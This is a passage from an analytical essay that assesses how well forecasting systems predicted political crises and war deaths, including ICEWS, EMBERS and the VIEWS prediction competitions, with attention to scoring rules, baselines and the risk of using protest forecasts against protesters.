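| Nepal | 19.8% | No | 0 |
| Thailand | 4.3% | No | 0 |
| 18 other countries | Below 1% | No | 0, except Cambodia (0.33) |

The model ranked the two countries that had insurgencies highest. Its Brier score, calculated from these averages, is 0.035, compared with 0.08 for a forecast of no insurgency anywhere. But both countries had had Maoist insurgencies for decades, so a no-change model would also have forecast them. The test included no new insurgency, so it cannot show whether the model could have forecast one.

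The team also scored itself generously. It called Nepal its only real false alarm because Bangladesh, Laos and Indonesia had at least a few insurgent events. It also suggested that Cambodia's single event was miscoded and was really part of a border clash with Thailand. Both arguments are reasonable, but the team made them after seeing the results. This was still the closest thing to a live test in the team's published work, although it covered only one kind of crisis over three months and the team did not publish the forecasts beforehand.

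### The dispute over the Arab Spring

In February 2011, as mass protests were bringing down Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, the journalist Noah Shachtman wrote in *Wired* that the US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on computer models to forecast unrest. Of that total, $38 million had gone to ICEWS and $90 million to more than 50 research labs for basic tools and theories. If any of the models had foreseen the upheaval in Egypt, he wrote, officials were keeping very quiet about it. The academic blog post *Political Models vs. Current Events* (Duck of Minerva, 2011) reprinted the main passages of his article.

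The Duke researchers replied in a Predictive Heuristics blog post, *Prediction versus Explanation*, that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time. They were right, and *Wired* had reported that there were no plans to use the system in the Middle East. ICEWS therefore made no forecast for Egypt. Shachtman's broader complaint was about the whole $125 million, and they did not address the other projects in their reply.

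Even with worldwide coverage, ICEWS might have missed the 2011 uprisings. The Duke team's later worldwide model, described earlier, identified 199 of 286 conflict months at a 50% cutoff, with 33 false alarms in 1,781 peaceful months, but it gave Libya and Syria almost no chance of civil war in the months when fighting began there. This is only indirect evidence about Egypt, because the model forecast civil war rather than mass protest.

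Human analysts had seen part of the danger. In August 2010 President Obama ordered a secret review of possible unrest in the Middle East. It concluded that many countries there were prone to unrest unless they made serious political changes, DW noted, citing the *New York Times*. Like a high ranking on a risk list, the review was a sound warning about where trouble might come, but it did not indicate when.

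### Paraguay and the missing warnings

ICEWS's best-known success came after it had expanded to most of the world. In June 2012, Paraguay's congress impeached and removed President Fernando Lugo within about a day. ICEWS had forecast a possible domestic political crisis there three months earlier, according to *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence. In the article, Mark Hoffman, a Lockheed manager, cited the case as an example of what the system could do.

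The forecast may well have been good, but it is impossible to tell from this account. The system forecast a "domestic political crisis," a broad category that includes strikes and power struggles, rather than an impeachment. The article gives no probability and does not mention how many other countries had a similar warning that month.

The last omission matters most, because an outsider would need the full list of warnings from March 2012 and a record of what followed to judge the Paraguay forecast. According to the article, the system covered 177 countries. With five kinds of crisis, that makes 885 forecasts a month, or more than 10,000 a year. If only one in fifty were a warning, there would be over 200 warnings a year, and some would come true by luck. Goodman's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* also credits another project, EMBERS, with predicting Lugo's impeachment,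 although its live warnings began only in November 2012, after the impeachment.

*ICEWS Events of Interest Ground Truth Data Set*, published by Lustick, O'Brien and colleagues, lists which of five types of crisis had occurred in each country and month. There is no comparable public archive of the forecasts, which would also be needed to check the system's accuracy. Lockheed Martin's product page, *Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS)*, claims an accuracy of "more than 80 percent" in one place and "greater than 90%" in another, without giving a test period, a baseline, or any figures for precision and recall.

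### What became of the system

The Pacific and Southern Commands tried out ICEWS in 2010 and 2011, and parts of it then moved into a planning network at US Strategic Command. By about 2015 it had become a "program of record", meaning it had a regular place in the defence budget.

The evidence of use is better for ICEWS's monitoring tools than for its forecasts. Lockheed's *ICEWS Publications* list describes the transfer to Strategic Command of iTRACE, a tool that charts trends in news events. Lockheed's product page also mentions military and intelligence analysts who use iTRACE. It describes the forecasting tool, iCAST, at length but names no users. This fits the test results, since a system that follows events closely can save an analyst a lot of reading even if it forecasts new crises poorly.

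The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament sponsored by the US government, offered a good opportunity for a public live test of ICEWS in 2013. It asked its volunteers whether an insurgency would begin in Chad or Mozambique by the following March, a question framed in ICEWS's own terms. The organisers gave the volunteers past ICEWS data to help, but not the system's forecasts, as a participant pointed out in the comments on Predictive Heuristics' *Prediction and Good Judgment* (2013). Comparing the two sets of forecasts would have taken very little effort.

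The event data continued after the research programme ended. A public version appeared on Harvard's Dataverse archive in March 2015, after a long delay, and was updated until April 2023. A post published by the NYU Center for Data Science estimated that the total investment in ICEWS, only part of which went on data, roughly equalled everything the National Science Foundation had spent on research in international relations and comparative politics over the same period.

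ICEWS's replacement, POLECAT, uses language models instead of dictionaries. According to Schrodt, the models learn each type of event from 250 to 500 examples and process whole passages instead of single sentences. This should reduce coding errors, but Schrodt had argued in his 2013 talk that more precise data might bring diminishing returns, since "there is no point in precisely measuring noise".

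### Other systems with closed records

Commercial forecasters have published even less. Recorded Future, a company that mined Twitter, blogs, news and UN food data, advertised a forecast about Yemen. Its chief executive, Christopher Ahlberg, volunteered in WGBH's *Predicting the Future* (2012) that events there "took five months longer than we predicted", and that the company had not predicted the Arab Spring. If a forecast has no closing date and still counts as correct five months late, it can hardly fail. The Harvard political scientist Gary King objected in the same WGBH report that one success picked from a hundred predictions proves little.

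Mark Abdollahian of Sentia Group, which had built dozens of models for government agencies, was more modest. He told *Wired* that all such models were bad and that his did better than human estimates, "but not by much". He compared this to blackjack, where a 4% edge makes real money. But a blackjack player has thousands of hands in which to profit from a small edge, while an embassy may face one coup in a decade. Abdollahian did not say which human estimates he meant or how he had compared them, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

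The best systems may be secret. AFCEA's article describes ICEWS as the unclassified version of technology that led to a classified programme, and governments have good reason not to publish forecasts that an ally will collapse. In a lecture at the University of Konstanz, *Major U.S. Forecasting Projects* (2013), Schrodt said there was "no systematic evidence" that the best models were classified and thought it much more likely that someone was selling snake oil. But he did not have access to everything either, and his own field competes with classified work for money. An agency could release its forecasts after five or ten years, when most of the diplomatic damage would have passed, so that outsiders could count the misses as well as the hits.

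## Did EMBERS forecast Latin American protests before they happened?

ICEWS never had an outside scorer whose results were public. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, included one in its Open Source Indicators programme. The programme aimed to forecast protests, disease outbreaks and elections from public data such as tweets, news reports and exchange rates. Virginia Tech, HRL Laboratories and BBN Technologies led the three competing teams. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, scored their forecasts. The scoring ran until March 2015, according to Reed in *Open Source Indicators Project*.

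Virginia Tech's system was EMBERS, short for Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates. *Researchers study new ways to forecast critical societal events* (Virginia Tech, 2012) announced a contract worth up to $13.36 million over three years, with money after the first year dependent on progress. From November 2012, EMBERS emailed about 40 alerts a day to IARPA and MITRE without human involvement, and the date of each email counted as the date of the forecast. The protest alerts covered ten countries, from Mexico to Argentina. Each gave a city, a day, the group that would protest, the reason and a probability, so they were far more detailed than the ICEWS forecasts, which covered whole countries and months.

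### Five models and a filter

The design appears in Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues (2014), in *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*. Five models worked separately on overlapping data:

- **Planned protest:** This model searched news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" and, in ordinary text, for a future date in the same sentence. A tweet counted only if users had retweeted it at least 20 times.
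- **Volume:** A regression estimated each country's chance of unrest from daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, and event data from ICEWS and GDELT.
- **Dynamic query expansion:** This model began with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found the tweets that contained them, added the most distinctive other words in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list settled. In Venezuela in 2014 it picked up protests about a shortage of toilet paper.
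- **Cascades:** This model measured how a topic spread from one Twitter user to the next, and estimated the chance of a protest about it the following day.
- **Baseline:** This model ignored current news. It looked for combinations of place, reason, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in MITRE's records for the past three months, and forecast them again two weeks ahead.

A final stage merged the results, deleted duplicates, filled in missing details with the most common values, and moved alerts for unlikely cities to more likely ones nearby. It also estimated each alert's quality score and could withhold the weak ones. With this filter, the most common quality score rose from about 2.25 to about 3.2 out of 4, but the system lost some recall. Filtering is a sensible way to spare analysts poor warnings, but it also means the team tuned the system to the scoring formula.

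### How MITRE scored an alert

MITRE's analysts searched each country's newspapers and compiled a monthly list of protests, the Gold Standard Report, without Virginia Tech's involvement. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) describes how one alert was matched to a protest on that list. On 3 March 2013, EMBERS forecast a protest in the Brazilian city of Curitiba with 100% probability. The closest match on MITRE's list was a protest in Matinhos, in the same state, which a newspaper reported on 9 March.

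| | Alert | Recorded protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Reason | Employment and wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 out of 4 |

The date score falls by a seventh for each day of error, and the place score reaches zero at 300 km. The score for the reason has three equal parts. Every protest alert gets the first part, which is for forecasting unrest at all. The other two are for the cause and for whether the protest was violent.

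This alert scored 3.09 even though it had the wrong day, town and cause. The average EMBERS alert at month 24 of the programme scored 3.1. A system with that average could usefully warn that people in education were restless in that part of Brazil, but it could not be relied on to send someone to a particular square on a particular day.

Evaluators had to match alerts to protests before scoring them. An alert could match a protest if both were in the same country, the forecast date was within seven days of the actual date, and the alert went out before the first news report. A stricter version also required the two locations to be within 300 km of each other. Each alert could match only one protest, and an algorithm chose the set of matches with the highest total quality.

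That choice resolves every doubt in the forecaster's favor, and it sometimes matched the earlier of two alerts to the later of two protests, and the later alert to the earlier protest. When Ramakrishnan's team banned such crossings, the number of matches and the quality score both fell, but EMBERS still outperformed a simple baseline.

### Results against the targets

IARPA set targets for the end of each of the three years.

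| | Month 12: target | Result | Month 24: target | Result | Month 36: target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 1 | 3.89 | 3 | 7.54 | 7 | 9.76 |
| Probability score | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Quality score | 3.0 | 2.57 | 3.25 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

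EMBERS met 11 of the 15 targets. It missed the quality target every year, though by less each time, and missed the last recall target by 0.01. An independent body kept the record for three years, so this is a much stronger live test than any known for ICEWS.

The precision of 87% is much higher than the 7% or 9% of the coup and state-failure lists, mostly because protests are much more common than coups. In *Using publicly visible social media to build detailed forecasts of civil unrest*, Compton, Lee and colleagues (2014), one of the rival teams, used a list of 4,825 separate protests that newspapers had reported in the same ten countries between July and November 2013. That is about three a day in the average country. An alert with a margin of seven days on either side would therefore have had about 47 protests to match in the average country, although other alerts competed for them. Under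 the looser rules, an alert for a random day in Mexico would probably have matched a protest.

Precision also depended on how many alerts the team chose to send. Because each match pairs one alert with one protest, precision times the number of alerts equals recall times the number of protests. The month 12 figures imply about 136 alerts for every 100 protests. By month 24 the team had cut this to about 69, and precision rose from 0.59 to 0.94 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.65. At month 36, with about 91 alerts for every 100 protests, precision and recall were both high, which is real progress.

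The probability score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. EMBERS passed this target every year, but the target was easy to reach without any skill at judging one alert against another. Giving every alert the same probability, equal to the precision at that month, would have scored 0.76 at month 12, 0.94 at month 24 and 0.89 at month 36, when the precision was 87%. EMBERS scored 0.72, 0.89 and 0.88. Nobody could have known the precision in advance, but at month 24 even a flat 100% on every alert would have beaten the system. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that alerts with higher probabilities matched more often, so the probabilities were some guide to which alerts to trust, though they were probably badly calibrated.

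### Against a simple baseline

None of IARPA's targets required a margin over a baseline, so the team made its own comparison with a base-rate model that issued alerts at the rate of protests in the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was higher than the model's by about 0.4 points under the looser matching rules and about 1.0 under the stricter ones. In 2013 EMBERS also sent almost twice as many alerts that were right in every field as the model did. The gap in quality score is wider under the stricter rules because the model's alerts usually matched some protest in the right country, but much less often one in the right area.

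In quiet months such as November 2013 the two did about equally well, but in months of upheaval EMBERS was nearly half a point ahead. In one month's results, no model within EMBERS beat its baseline model, which relied on simple repetition. The baseline had an average quality score of 3.0, against 2.97 for dynamic query expansion, 2.88 for the volume model and 2.76 for the planned-protest model. The cascades model also scored 3.0, but it issued alerts for just two countries.

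Muthiah and colleagues also tested the system only on surprising events. For each month, they used the previous three months to estimate how many protests to expect for each combination of country, group and reason, and kept the combinations where the actual number was more than five standard deviations higher. This gave 13 surges, including Brazil in June 2013, Venezuela in February 2014 and Mexico in October 2014. EMBERS had better recall on these surges than the base-rate model, which could not forecast them.

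This is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers picked months that looked nothing like the previous three and compared EMBERS with a model based only on those three. That baseline was bound to fail, just as a no-change model is bound to miss the onset of war. The test also measured recall only on surges that happened, so it did not penalize overprediction, such as in February 2015, when EMBERS forecast too many protests by Colombian truckers.

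### Announced protests and the meaning of lead time

Organisers of a big march have to tell people where and when to come. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, report that in countries where unrest is lawful, more than 75% of protests are planned, organised or announced in advance. During Brazil's protests of June 2013, the planned-protest model supplied about 68% of EMBERS's alerts. Much of EMBERS's work was therefore finding announcements and putting them in a standard form. This helps analysts who cannot read thousands of Portuguese and Spanish pages a day, but it is a different skill from predicting that unrest will break out in a peaceful city.

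The EMBERS team sorted protests by whether their cause and timing are known beforehand. Both are known for planned protests. Recurring protests have a known timing, such as the regular gatherings of mothers whose children disappeared under the Argentine and Chilean dictatorships. For spontaneous protests, the grievance is known but the timing is not, because they need a trigger, such as a video of police brutality. The team regarded forecasting these as unfinished work, since a forecaster has to distinguish the incident that sets off a protest from the many that do not. For upheavals with neither a known cause nor a known date, such as the rise of Islamic State, the team thought forecasting the start might not be feasible.

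IARPA wanted systems that would "beat the news", so it measured lead time from the alert to the first newspaper report, not to the protest. In the Curitiba example, the official lead time was six days, but the protest took place five days after the alert. If a protest took place on Monday and the papers covered it on Thursday, an alert sent on Wednesday would still count, with a lead time of one day. A system could therefore have met the first-year target of one day by detecting protests on Twitter after they happened but before newspapers reported them.

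Slow reporting cannot explain EMBERS's average lead time of 9.76 days. The baseline model may explain some of it, since it sent all its alerts two weeks ahead regardless of the news. Muthiah and colleagues found that the planned-protest model alone had an average lead time of only 4.08 days. Alert quality fell as lead time grew, then rose again for the longest lead times, because Facebook event pages and similar announcements give exact details far in advance.

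### The surges it caught and the ones it missed

Brazil's protests of June 2013 began over a rise in public transport fares from 3 to 3.20 reais and grew into a movement of millions against corruption and police brutality. EMBERS missed the start but caught the later jump in numbers and the spread from city to city. It also correctly forecast that the general population would take part, not just one group. Many of the later protests coincided with matches in football's Confederations Cup, and most of the alerts were for host cities. About 5,000 people clashed with police at the semi-final in Fortaleza, and EMBERS had issued an alert for that protest the day before. Its alerts for the 30 June protests in Rio de Janeiro and Salvador predicted them for 28 and 29 June.

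Later accounts omit that EMBERS missed the start of the protests. NOVA Next's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future* (2014) credited it with predicting the demonstrations against rising fares, and Virginia Tech's *EMBERS project recognized with Test of Time Award* (2025) lists the Brazilian protests among its successful forecasts. The start is the most important part for a government to forecast, because once huge crowds have filled the streets for a week, people already expect more.

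EMBERS did better in Venezuela in early 2014. It picked up some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal, after the attempted rape of a student there, and correctly forecast that students would lead the protests and that they would turn violent. But one alert the team published, for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February, went only a little beyond the news. Its sources included an article from the day before, and the summary mentioned a march to the Interior Ministry planned for the 18th. Three people had already died in protests on the 12th.

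EMBERS had mixed results in Mexico. In September 2014, police opened fire on students from a teacher-training college in Ayotzinapa, and 43 of them disappeared. EMBERS forecast the early October rise in protests about three days ahead. It then missed bursts of protest on 13 and 22 October, but forecast one on 29 October and two more in early November.

EMBERS's worst failure in Mexico came on 1 December, when protests reached a sharp one-day peak. It had forecast a nationwide event that day but not the individual cities, so it got the number of protests badly wrong. Protesters had chosen the date because it was the second anniversary of President Peña Nieto taking office, and they wrote it on Twitter as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise as a date.

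A similar fault caused the miss in Brazil in March 2015, when about a million people demanded the removal of President Dilma Rousseff. EMBERS caught the beginning of the protests this time but not their sudden rise. The team had just replaced the program that finds dates in text. The new program did not support Portuguese, so the developers had translated its Spanish rules, but the translated rules failed on phrases such as "in fourteen days". The planned-protest model depended on those dates and lost much of its recall in Brazil, the largest country EMBERS covered. The team repaired the rules with the help of language experts. A backtest on well-prepared data would not have shown how much a routine software update could harm a forecasting system in use.

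### With and without social media

EMBERS became known for predicting the future with Twitter, as the title of Goodman's article put it. The team tested this description by removing each kind of source in turn.

| | Quality score | Lead time | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without social media | +8% | +30% | +79% | −33% |
| Without news and blogs | −16% | −55% | +35% | −14% |

Without Twitter and Facebook, EMBERS would have missed many more protests, but its remaining alerts would have been earlier and far more reliable. News and blogs supplied most of the lead time because formal calls to protest tend to appear there. Removing Twitter and Facebook raised precision by 79%, which is possible only if the full system's precision was below 0.56 in this test, well short of the official 0.87 and 0.94. The test may therefore have used a version with lighter filtering, so the figures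 are a better guide to what each source contributed than to the size of the effect in the live system.

### The rival teams

HRL's system was much simpler than EMBERS and easier to check. Compton and colleagues kept only tweets and Tumblr posts that contained one of 44 protest words, a future date and, after some filtering, a location they could infer. On 1 March 2013 they began with 144,167 tweets that contained a protest word. Of these, 1,512 also contained a future date, and only 36 passed the location filter, few enough for one person to read.

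The HRL team also used a much stricter test than the official one, counting a forecast as correct only if a protest took place on exactly the right day and within 100 km. Of its 2,596 forecasts from July to November 2013, 1,192 were correct, or 46%. Those hits covered at most a quarter of the 4,825 protests in the news. Only 583 forecasts matched GDELT's automatically coded events. The average lead time over the life of the system was 3.8 days. HRL's 46% is not directly comparable with the 87% for EMBERS because the matching rules were so different. Testing both systems under the same strict rules would have been more informative than either figure.

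HRL's system also under-reported the first wave of protests in Brazil in June 2013, though it caught the rise at the end of the month. Since two teams with different methods under-reported the same wave, the cause was probably that there was little public planning to detect, rather than a bug in EMBERS.

EMBERS won the tournament in March 2014, according to *Network Science*, a project page of Virginia Tech's Discovery Analytics Center, which ran EMBERS. The physicist Neil Johnson, who led another group in the programme, tried to describe the escalation of all lopsided conflicts with one equation, from babies demanding attention to the Troubles in Northern Ireland, according to NOVA Next.

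### What happened to EMBERS

Nobody has published evidence that EMBERS changed a government decision. In March 2014 its researchers told NOVA Next that it had no part in day-to-day intelligence work. Muthiah and colleagues describe how analysts used the alerts. Some asked for as many as possible and filtered them by hand, while others wanted only a few reliable ones for a country they were studying. Roff (2020) concludes in the Brookings Institution paper *Uncomfortable Ground Truths* that EMBERS operated for several years but only as a research activity. Trajectory's *Success and Failure* notes that most IARPA programmes become classified when they pass to the intelligence agencies, so secret use remains possible.

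EMBERS expanded to the Middle East and North Africa, but its independent scoring did not last. MITRE's analysts stopped coding protests by hand in March 2015, and in 2016 two members of the Virginia Tech team proposed software called AutoGSR to extend the list of protests automatically. Roff objects that this replaced a true record with more estimates, which may count one protest several times if many newspapers cover it. She also criticises the part of the system that measured the emotional tone of text. It relied on Florida psychology students' ratings of English words, which the developers had translated into Spanish and Portuguese. While MITRE was scoring the alerts, a weak component mattered little because the results would show whether the whole system worked. Without MITRE's scores, her criticism is much harder to dismiss.

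IARPA moved on to signals intelligence, or intercepted communications. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, delays and noise in public information had limited the programme's accuracy. Virginia Tech's team has since adapted EMBERS to forecast mass migration, cyberattacks and traffic incidents. In August 2025 the 2014 paper won a Test of Time award from the data-mining conference where the team presented it.

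### Forecasting protest as a tool against protesters

Governments might use protest forecasts to identify people they want to stop. In *Future Protest Made Risky*, Grill (2021) studied 53 research papers on predicting unrest, with EMBERS among the largest projects. The papers mostly treated protest as a risk to national security or business and included almost nothing of protesters' views. Many presented strike forecasts as a benefit to companies, which Grill links to the industry that helps employers avoid unions. Grill also argues that predicting unrest is hard to separate from detecting it. EMBERS supports this argument because it relied on public calls to protest, and finding those calls a few days early means monitoring the organisers.

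The programme's rules barred teams from tracking individuals, apart from public figures such as politicians. David Mares, a political scientist on the EMBERS team, told NOVA Next that the team was not looking for "Juanito in La Paz", but that he was learning it could find him if it wanted to. Dan Braha, a complexity scientist outside the project, warned that if Iran or China had such forecasts, they could "arrest people before it happens".

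Muthiah and colleagues answer that protest is useful because governments learn from it what citizens care about enough to make sacrifices for. A government that learns of a grievance early from a forecast can respond to it, and people may not need to march. The researchers accept that both democracies and dictatorships could abuse the technology, but think the remedy is transparent and accountable government, not a ban on the science. They add that some dictatorships collapse instead of negotiating because they do not know what their citizens think, so better information might ease a peaceful transition, as in Chile or Brazil.

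The reply that forecasts can help governments address grievances works best for forecasts of why people are angry. EMBERS alerts also gave the city, the day and the group. A police commander needs those details, but a government can lower a bus fare without them. A government that learns of a grievance only from an alert will find it easier to block a square for a day than to change a policy, and the reply gives no reason to expect a dictatorship to choose differently.

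## Do conflict-fatality models beat simple baselines on the real future?

EMBERS lost its independent scorers in 2015. Forecasts of war deaths are easier to score, because the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts those deaths whether or not anyone has forecast them. VIEWS, the early-warning system of PRIO and Uppsala University, uses these counts to make and score its forecasts. PRIO publishes every VIEWS forecast along with the code, so outsiders can look up its forecasts for months that have since passed.

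The VIEWS team has also run two competitions, in 2020 and 2024, in which other researchers forecast war deaths before they happened. All entries had the same deadline and were scored against the same death counts, so the competitions are the best available evidence on whether complex models beat simple ones.

### The 2020 competition

By 2020, models were good at forecasting that violence would continue where it had recently occurred, but poor at forecasting that it would rise or fall. The VIEWS team therefore asked other researchers to forecast changes in violence (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi 2022, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*). Fifteen teams entered. They had until 30 September 2020 to submit forecasts for each month from October 2020 to March 2021, and could cover African countries, 55 km squares of Africa, or both. Their latest data came from August, so they were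 forecasting two to seven months ahead.

The quantity to forecast was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths:

change = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in August + 1)

On this scale, a rise from 100 deaths to 270 counts about the same as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700, since both are close to +1. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The three outside experts on the scoring committee noted the drawback that going from peace to ten deaths counts about the same as going from ten to 100.

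The organisers supplied two reference models, a benchmark random forest that used more than 400 variables and a no-change model that carried August's deaths forward. The main score was the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the forecast change and the actual one.

For October 2020, every country-level entry beat the benchmark on every score. But the benchmark was easy to beat, because it was the only model that did much worse in the live months than in the backtest on 2017–2019, probably because it had fitted the past too closely.

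| | Best average MSE, October 2020 to March 2021 | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Felix Ettensperger, 0.656 | Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, 0.732 |
| 55 km squares | Vito D'Orazio and Yu Lin, 0.025 | Benjamin Radford, 0.031 |

Ettensperger averaged several algorithms based on decision trees, while Mueller and Rauh combined past violence with topics in the news. An MSE of 0.656 corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 on the log scale, or a factor of about 2.2. Most of the error came from countries where deaths rose or fell. Errors for the squares are lower only because almost every square has no deaths in any given month. D'Orazio and Lin did best on squares but poorly on countries.

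The backtest predicted the live ranking well. The same two entries led it at each level, although Mueller and Rauh were ahead of Ettensperger.

### Losing to a forecast of no change

The VIEWS team also designed a score for the competition, called Targeted Absolute Distance with Direction Augmentation, or TADDA. It is the absolute gap between the forecast change and the actual change, plus a penalty if the forecast had the wrong direction, such as a rise in deaths where there was a fall. The penalty does not apply to errors below about 5%. The score seems well suited to users who want to know whether deaths in a war will rise or fall.

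On TADDA, every country-level entry did worse than the no-change model. At the grid-square level, the entries by D'Orazio and Lin and by a team led by Cornelius Fritz beat it in some months.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a country has a 70% chance of no change in deaths and a 30% chance of a +1 change, so the average change is +0.3. The table shows the expected scores for two forecasts, where lower is better.

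| Forecast | Expected TADDA | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A rise of 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The best forecast under MSE is the mean outcome, while the best under a score based on absolute error, such as TADDA, is the median, which in most countries is no change. Teams that aimed for a low MSE, as the call for entries encouraged, forecast small changes in many places and lost points on TADDA for each one that did not happen. The original version of TADDA also treated zero as both positive and negative, so a forecast of no change could never have the wrong direction.

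The scoring committee thought that no model could beat the no-change model on this version of TADDA, and ranked the entries on MSE alone. The organisers replied that some of the entries for squares had beaten the no-change model. But they agreed that a revised version of TADDA would have been better, and found that a few more entries would have beaten the no-change model if TADDA had used squared gaps. The organisers had told entrants from the start that MSE was the main score, so dropping TADDA after seeing the results is less suspect than such a change would usually be.

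Accounts of the result differ. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, a PRIO blog post, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) report that the models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline model. Hegre and colleagues report in their article on the 2024 competition that the no-change model beat most of the entries on common scores. The hopeful account fits the comparison with the random forest, and the cautious one fits the comparison with the no-change model. The second comparison matters more to users, because anyone can forecast no change without building a model.

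### How the Tigray war affected the scores

A few wars dominated the six live months. Fighting broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, about five weeks after the deadline, and killed more than 1,300 people in a single month. Errors jumped in February 2021, when deaths rose abruptly in Tigray and Mali and fell sharply in Mozambique. Changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique outweighed those everywhere else in Africa. Most entries also missed the violence in Tanzania in October 2020, when Islamic State fighters crossed the border from Mozambique.

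With so few events, live scores can be erratic. In the backtest, forecasts further ahead were generally less accurate. In the live test, almost every entry did better on March 2021, seven months ahead, than on October 2020, two months ahead. The organisers put this down mainly to chance. Deaths mostly rose in March, and the models were better at forecasting rises than falls.

The organisers also resampled the live results 1,000 times to see how much of the difference between entries was noise. For several country-level entries, the gap to Mueller and Rauh's model was too small to distinguish from zero. The live test could therefore separate good entries from poor ones but not reliably rank the good ones.

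### What the ensemble added

The VIEWS team combined the entries into an ensemble, weighting each by its accuracy in the backtest. The ensemble's forecasts were better than the average entry's, and the organisers presented this as an important success.

For a simple average, however, arithmetic guarantees this result when the score is squared error:

error of the average forecast = average error of the forecasts − spread of the forecasts

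The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. If one model forecasts a change of +0.4, another forecasts −0.2, and the actual change is zero, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast, +0.1, has a squared error of 0.01, which is lower by 0.09, the spread. The difference equals the spread whatever the outcome, so the squared error of an unweighted average is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Weighting the entries weakens this guarantee slightly.

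The ensemble did not beat the best single entry for either countries or squares, although it came a close second for countries in October. One reason was that it gave little weight to forecasts from a team led by Andreas Lindholm because they had done poorly on squares in the backtest. In the live months, that team's forecasts were among the best.

Averaging the entries had a modest advantage, since nobody knew in September 2020 which one would win and users of an average did not have to guess. But adding more models did not always help. For March 2021, five of the nine country-level entries contributed nothing to a simple average or made it worse.

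### Two forecasts with the same average

In 2024 the organisers asked for a whole distribution of death counts. Hegre and colleagues explain why by comparing two forecasts that both average 1.2 deaths. One is the forecast described earlier, with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths. (The article has one death here instead of two, but that would give an average of 0.6.)

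A score that uses only the average cannot tell these forecasts apart, but the competition's main score, the CRPS, can. Lower is better.

| What happens | 99% none, 1% 120 deaths | 40% none, 60% two deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| 2 deaths | 1.97 | 0.32 |
| 120 deaths | 117.6 | 118.3 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who wants early warnings. If 120 people die, the forecast that gave this outcome some probability scores only 0.6% better than the one that did not. The CRPS gives a forecast very little credit for assigning a small probability to a disaster, even when the disaster happens.

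The organisers therefore added a log score, which depends on how much probability a forecast gave to the range that contained the actual count. If 101–250 people died, a forecast that gave that range a 1% chance scores much better than one that gave it no chance. The organisers still used the CRPS for the main ranking.

The thirteen teams submitted 23 models, according to PRIO. The country forecasts covered the whole world, and the grid-square forecasts covered Africa and the Middle East. The models ranged from random forests to transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. PRIO put all the forecasts on a public dashboard in July, so nobody could quietly revise them later.

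### Conflictology

The organisers' strongest benchmark was Conflictology, which treats each of a place's last 12 monthly death counts as equally likely in any future month. If a country had nine months without deaths and three with 5, 12 and 40 deaths, Conflictology gives it a 75% chance of no deaths and a one-in-twelve chance of each of the other counts in every month of the next year. One version for squares also uses counts from the eight neighbouring squares, which gives 108 past counts instead of 12.

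The idea behind Conflictology comes from weather forecasting, where researchers have long used the past record as a benchmark. The organisers added Conflictology after the competition began, on the advice of the scoring committee, so they do not use it in the official scoring. Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker had already entered a model based on the same idea.

Hegre and colleagues tested the benchmarks on past years. The table shows the average CRPS for countries.

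| Year | No deaths anywhere | Last known month continues | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| 2019 | 23.0 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 2020 | 32.0 | 23.7 | 21.3 |
| 2021 | 87.3 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| 2022 | 121.0 | 131.0 | 124.0 |
| 2023 | 53.5 | 679.0 | 50.4 |
| Average | 56.8 | 158.2 | 49.4 |

Conflictology was the best of the three in every year except 2022, when a forecast of no deaths anywhere narrowly beat it.

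The no-change model, in the middle column, did very badly in 2023 because its forecast for the whole year came from a single month, October 2022. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) gives the matching scores for squares. These imply that almost all of the error came from one square, where the model forecast about 120,000 deaths in every month of 2023. The squares cover only Africa and the Middle East, so that square was almost certainly in Tigray, where a peace agreement ended the war in November 2022.

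A single extreme month affects Conflictology's score much less than the no-change model's. If a place had 120,000 deaths in the latest observed month, none in the previous eleven, and none in the month being forecast, the no-change model's CRPS would be about 120,000. Conflictology would give the extreme count a probability of one in twelve, so its score would be (1/12)² × 120,000, or about 833.

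### Results from the live year

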